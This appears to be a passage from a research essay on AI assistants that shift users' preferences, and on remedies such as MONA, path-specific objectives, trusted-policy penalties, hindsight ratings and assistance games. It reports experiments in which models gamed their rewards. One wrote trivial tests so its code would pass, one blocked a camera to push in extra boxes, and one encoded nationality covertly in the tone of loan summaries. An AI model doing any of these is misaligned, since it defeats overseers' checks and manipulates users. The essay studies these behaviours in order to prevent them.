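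Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI at the end, even after allowing for their earlier preference. This could be because people who warm to a chatbot tell it more about their feelings. If validation is the cause, an agent rewarded for users' ratings could produce the same shift without aiming to, because validation also tends to earn good ratings.

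The shift isn't necessarily harmful. In related experiments by Shi and colleagues, people had one five-minute conversation about an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to the stranger. People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected. Some of them may have learned something true about chatbots, which is a good reason to change one's mind. It would be more troubling if their friends had come to seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such an effect from a study with 12 sessions over three weeks.

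Repeated use may affect users more than the chatbot's design does. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, found that several effects on users grew from session to session by similar amounts in every experimental group. Users felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves, though the study can't establish whether one caused the other.

Some preferences seem stable. *PRISM-X* showed 530 people their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written roughly 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their views. People easily agree with their own words, and someone's general description of good AI behaviour could stay the same while they gradually stop calling their friends. Still, the result is evidence that a couple of years of using AI does not change everything people want from it.

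### Which self has authority

Derek the poet comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian socialist who will inherit great estates signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her husband can't release her from it. Alice's assistant is in the wife's position, and the case for obeying the earlier Alice is that she foresaw the later request and ruled it out.

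The opposite view is that the person who lives with the result should judge it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have examined a standard often used to defend nudges, that nudges should leave people better off as judged by themselves. The standard gives no clear answer when a nudge changes what the person wants, as it does with both Bob and Diana. Richard Pettigrew argues for a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), in which a decision gives some weight to the person's past, present and future selves. An agent that followed this advice would still need to know what weights to use, and it could gain by creating future selves who are easy to please.

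Others appeal to a judge who is better placed than any of a person's actual selves. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the facts and is impartial and calm. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Both ideas amount to the privileged objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state to give feedback from it. An assistant can still move Alice a little closer to it by making sure she knows how fast food affects her condition before she decides.

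They conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what an agent should optimise when people change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Similarly, societies hold elections even though social choice theorists have proved that no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

The comparison with human helpers is fair up to a point. A friend who had promised to keep Alice off fast food might remind her of the promise, argue a little and then let her order. Another might refuse to place the order. Most people would accept either, but few would accept a friend who spent months quietly persuading her that her health didn't matter to make her more pleasant company. People can often agree on which methods are unacceptable without agreeing on which version of Alice is right. But a friend isn't trying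 to maximise Alice's satisfaction score, and doesn't learn from millions of other people which reassurances work best.

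## Which design changes weaken the incentive to influence people, and what do they cost?

Even if people never agree on which version of Alice should judge her assistant, designers can try to remove the assistant's incentive to change her. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but each gives up part of what Silver and Sutton proposed, usually long-term learning from real consequences or detailed knowledge of the user.

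### Approving plans in advance

An assistant could earn better ratings in week four by lowering the user's expectations in week one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this trick, because training credits the first message with the later ratings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action $a$ in situation $s$, the agent maximises only

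$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. The week-four ratings would add nothing to the reward for lowering expectations, and an overseer who read the message would probably disapprove of it.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for its current step, honestly or not, so MONA does not discourage flattery that earns a good rating immediately.

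Researchers tested MONA on three tasks in which cheating took at least two steps. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on the researchers' own hidden tests.

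Another task was a small grid world where the agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera was meant to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block its view and push in a second. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the rate was 0.0%, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

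The overseer in that experiment was ideal, because its approval came from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced it with trained classifiers, which are closer to what a real system would have. The agent still didn't cheat, but in the best run it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so it may just have been too short.

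The third task shows that prejudgement is essential to the method. Gemini rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes, using the score a frozen model got when it finished each application. Farquhar and colleagues warn that approval from a prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders who noticed the signals would forecast a high score.

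MONA therefore limits agents to plans that people can recognise as good, which is the limit Silver and Sutton want to remove. Top players thought AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to find such a move. In Go that is purely a loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. In health, a plan that no doctor understands might be brilliant or might be a way to game the heart-rate monitor, and the doctor can't tell which. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can probably still detect and patch cheating in them.

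A compromise is to count real rewards for the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. In the grid world, counting real rewards over more steps helped the agent do its job when approval was noisy, but it also made cheating more likely.

Recent tests on language-model agents support the worry about long tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding agents' success on the measured task and on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Having the agents criticise their own work reduced cheating only under narrow conditions, and the benefit didn't reliably carry over to other kinds of problem. The growing gap is evidence of the problem MONA addresses but not a test of MONA, because working for more steps isn't the same as counting reward further ahead in training.

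### Giving no credit for changing the user

MONA removes credit for every later effect of an action, including the good ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing credit only for effects that pass through "delicate state". These are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's preferences or political beliefs.

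Suppose a fitness agent's reward is its user's satisfaction. A message can raise satisfaction along two causal paths:

$$\text{message} \to \text{walks the user takes} \to \text{satisfaction}$$

$$\text{message} \to \text{walks the user wants to take} \to \text{satisfaction}$$

Suppose a user wants to take five walks a week but takes two, and their satisfaction is 10 minus the number of walks they fall short by. An encouraging message leads them to take a third walk, while a soothing one convinces them that two are plenty.

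| Message | Walks taken | Walks wanted | Satisfaction | Score with the path through wants cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Encouraging | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Soothing | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

An ordinary agent sends the soothing message. A path-specific agent sends the encouraging one, because it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $U$ is total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the delicate state would have been if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$, such as sending nothing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a simple test for whether an agent has an incentive to control something: would it matter if the agent could choose its effect on that thing separately from its other effects? The ordinary fitness agent would gain by setting the number of walks wanted to two. With the path cut, it would gain nothing.

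The agent can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If a doctor tells the user to walk only twice a week, the default value of "walks wanted" falls to two and the agent adjusts. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1, but it uses the short path if the person ended up in the river by accident.

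They also tested the method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are harmless.

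The method also has to predict what the user would have wanted without the agent. Beyond a single step, experiments on users can't establish what that would have been without further assumptions. Treating the user's current preferences as fixed is simpler but risks the same lock-in that happened to Bob.

Deciding which paths to cut is also hard for an assistant that gives advice, because most of its honest effects pass through the user's mind. An explanation of how walking lowers blood pressure, for example, works by changing what the user believes and perhaps what they want. If the designer cuts every path through beliefs and wants, the assistant gets no credit for explaining or motivating. Leaving some paths open requires someone to decide which changes of mind count as help.

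### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid that decision. Their work on correlated proxies, which includes the insulin experiment with a cost-saving reward, starts from how designers choose a proxy. Average speed looks like a good reward for traffic control because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. They call a proxy $\tilde R$ "$r$-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces. Since they define reward hacking as doing worse than that policy on the true reward, they penalise the agent for entering territory where nobody has checked the correlation. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

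$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{trusted}})}$$

Here $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ is the expected proxy reward, $\mu$ is how often a policy produces each combination of situation and action, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy. The $\chi^2$ term grows as the agent spends more time in combinations that are rare under the trusted policy. A weaker proxy requires a heavier penalty, so the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ rises from 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9 to 0.92 when $r$ is 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if the agent's penalised score is higher than the trusted policy's, the agent's true reward is also higher.

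The table shows true reward in three tasks besides the insulin pump. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Penalising the agent for departing from a trusted policy prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. The penalised agent achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in traffic control, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and staying close to a mediocre policy doesn't teach an agent to account for it.

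These results are somewhat flattering, because the researchers reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this problem and propose a more cautious method. Their agent prepares for the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy:

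$$\max_\pi \min_{R} J(\pi, R)$$

Liu and colleagues tested the new method on five tasks, including training a language model with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The method did better than the earlier penalty in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. But the designer still has to guess the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

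A penalty of this kind protects users only as well as the trusted policy does. If the policy comes from good human coaches who rarely make their clients dependent on them, the assistant will lose reward for making its users dependent. A policy taken from salespeople who pressure customers would let the assistant pressure its users without penalty. The penalty also applies to excellent plans that no coach has tried. Silver's company wants an agent that learns without human data, and that agent would have no human policy to stay close to.

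### Ratings given after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the user's rating as the reward but changes when the user gives it. A shopper who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution is pleased with the shopping assistant until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates the shopper's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator sees both before rating the conversation. What the assistant says doesn't change the television's resolution, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

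Two versions of Llama-3-8B were trained, one on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, with a larger language model acting as the shopper. Then 200 people used the assistants to choose products that met particular requirements. In the table, buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable product scores up to 1, with the cheapest scoring highest.

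| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The hindsight version's average score on standard tests of whether a model invents facts also improved, from 0.44 before training to 0.50 after, although it was trained only on shopping conversations.

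Rating in hindsight preserves the most of Silver and Sutton's proposal, since it makes ratings more grounded. If the person waits for the real consequences, the main drawback is delay. If a model simulates them, the agent learns from predictions instead of experience. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages, such as the effects of a year of exercise. Hindsight also fails when the person never discovers the harm or has come to like it. Alice, who eats fast food without guilt, would still give her assistant a good rating a year later.

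Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities, because their loan experiment showed that approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step cheating. This is compatible with the shopping assistant result, because that assistant has only one short conversation in which to mislead its customer, and hindsight exposes the lie. An assistant that works with someone for a year can prepare the outcomes the person will later judge, and hindsight might reward it for doing so. MONA blocks such preparation but wouldn't prevent the lie about the television if the approval were the customer's immediate rating. Designers can't apply both methods to the same rating, because hindsight feedback requires the rater to see the outcome, which MONA rules out.

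### Feedback as evidence of a hidden goal

In the methods so far, a better rating or measurement still earns the agent more reward. In an assistance game, feedback only tells the agent what would earn reward. The game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share the reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ stands for the goal, which only the person knows. The assistant tries to maximise this shared reward while working out $\theta$ from what the person does.

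Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to its user preferring evening runs or morning walks, and a user who answers freely names their real preference 90% of the time. If the user freely says "walks", the probability that they prefer walks rises to 90%. If the assistant pressures the user into saying "walks" regardless of their preference, the probability stays at 50%. The assistant therefore gains nothing from the pressure, while a system that only collects good feedback might gain a lot from it.

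Until recently, researchers had solved such games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ designs. A simulated human completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 79.8% with 158 actions when the assistant helped.

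A standard model-free algorithm was almost no help in the same game. Placing blocks without knowing the plan usually lost reward, so the algorithm learned to build very little. The successful assistant predicted the human's actions and used those predictions to plan. In one case it built the walls too tall, and when a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

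The result shows that assistance games can work on a large problem. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because this assistant could only move around and place or break blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the approach to train language models, which could flatter and mislead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, and proposes learning methods for communication games, a special case.

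A more serious objection is that the assistant may have the wrong model of the person. If it mistakes a pressured answer for a free one, it becomes 90% sure of something it has no evidence for. A fitness assistant would need to know how tiredness, politeness and its own earlier messages affect what users tell it. The game also fixes $\theta$ at the start, so it doesn't specify what the assistant should do when Alice's goal changes.

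If Silver and Sutton adopted this approach, they would not treat a watch reading or a reward network's output as the reward itself. A lower resting heart rate would be evidence of success for a user who wanted to be fitter, but irrelevant for one who wanted company on walks. The agent would need to start with a range of possible goals, which someone would have to supply or learn from data about people.

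### Withholding data about people

Another approach is to withhold personal data from the agent, which prevents targeting but not tactics that work on most people. The online shop's pushy message doubled sales among half its customers and eliminated them among the rest, so an agent that couldn't tell the groups apart had no reason to send it. But if the message doubled sales among 60% of customers, sending it to all 10,000 would produce about 240 sales instead of 200, and the agent would gain by pressuring everybody.

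Keeping the data out is also difficult. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the decision step was never given the applicant's nationality, but the model still passed it on through its summary. The summary for a Welsh teacher stressed that the loan was small compared with the teacher's income, while the one for an English teacher with identical finances warned of "extremely low disposable income".

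In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. So it learned to hide nationality for some reason other than the penalty for mentioning it. An agent can often infer a fact it never receives, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did when they had no notes on their users.

Rewarding only aggregates such as total sales or profit doesn't solve the problem either, as the online shop and Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms showed.

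Signals that involve no people give stronger protection, but only if the agent's actions don't involve people either. An agent that searches for strong materials in a simulator has nobody to influence. An agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide levels would have a reason to influence voters and officials if it could write to them, even though the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers who used only such signals would have to give up the health assistant and the language tutor, since both are meant to change what a person can do.

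### The model that protection requires

Withholding data conflicts with several other remedies. A path-specific agent that protects users' wants needs an estimate of what they would have wanted. An assistance game needs a model of how people express their goals, and simulated hindsight needs one of how they will act on advice. Recognising manipulation also takes much of the knowledge needed to manipulate someone. A simple reminder agent with three averages lacks that knowledge, so it can't exploit a user's guilt, but it also can't detect that its reminders are making the user feel guilty.

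It therefore matters which system contains the model. In the main shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, a separate, larger language model simulated the shoppers, and the assistant received only the resulting feedback. Designers can similarly calculate a path-specific objective in a training simulator without giving the agent the forecast of what users would have wanted. The Minecraft assistant, by contrast, had to contain its own model of the player because it used that model's predictions to plan.

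The agent can still learn about people from its rewards even if the model is kept separate. The risk is smaller if the agent, like HeartSteps, also has few ways to use what it learns.
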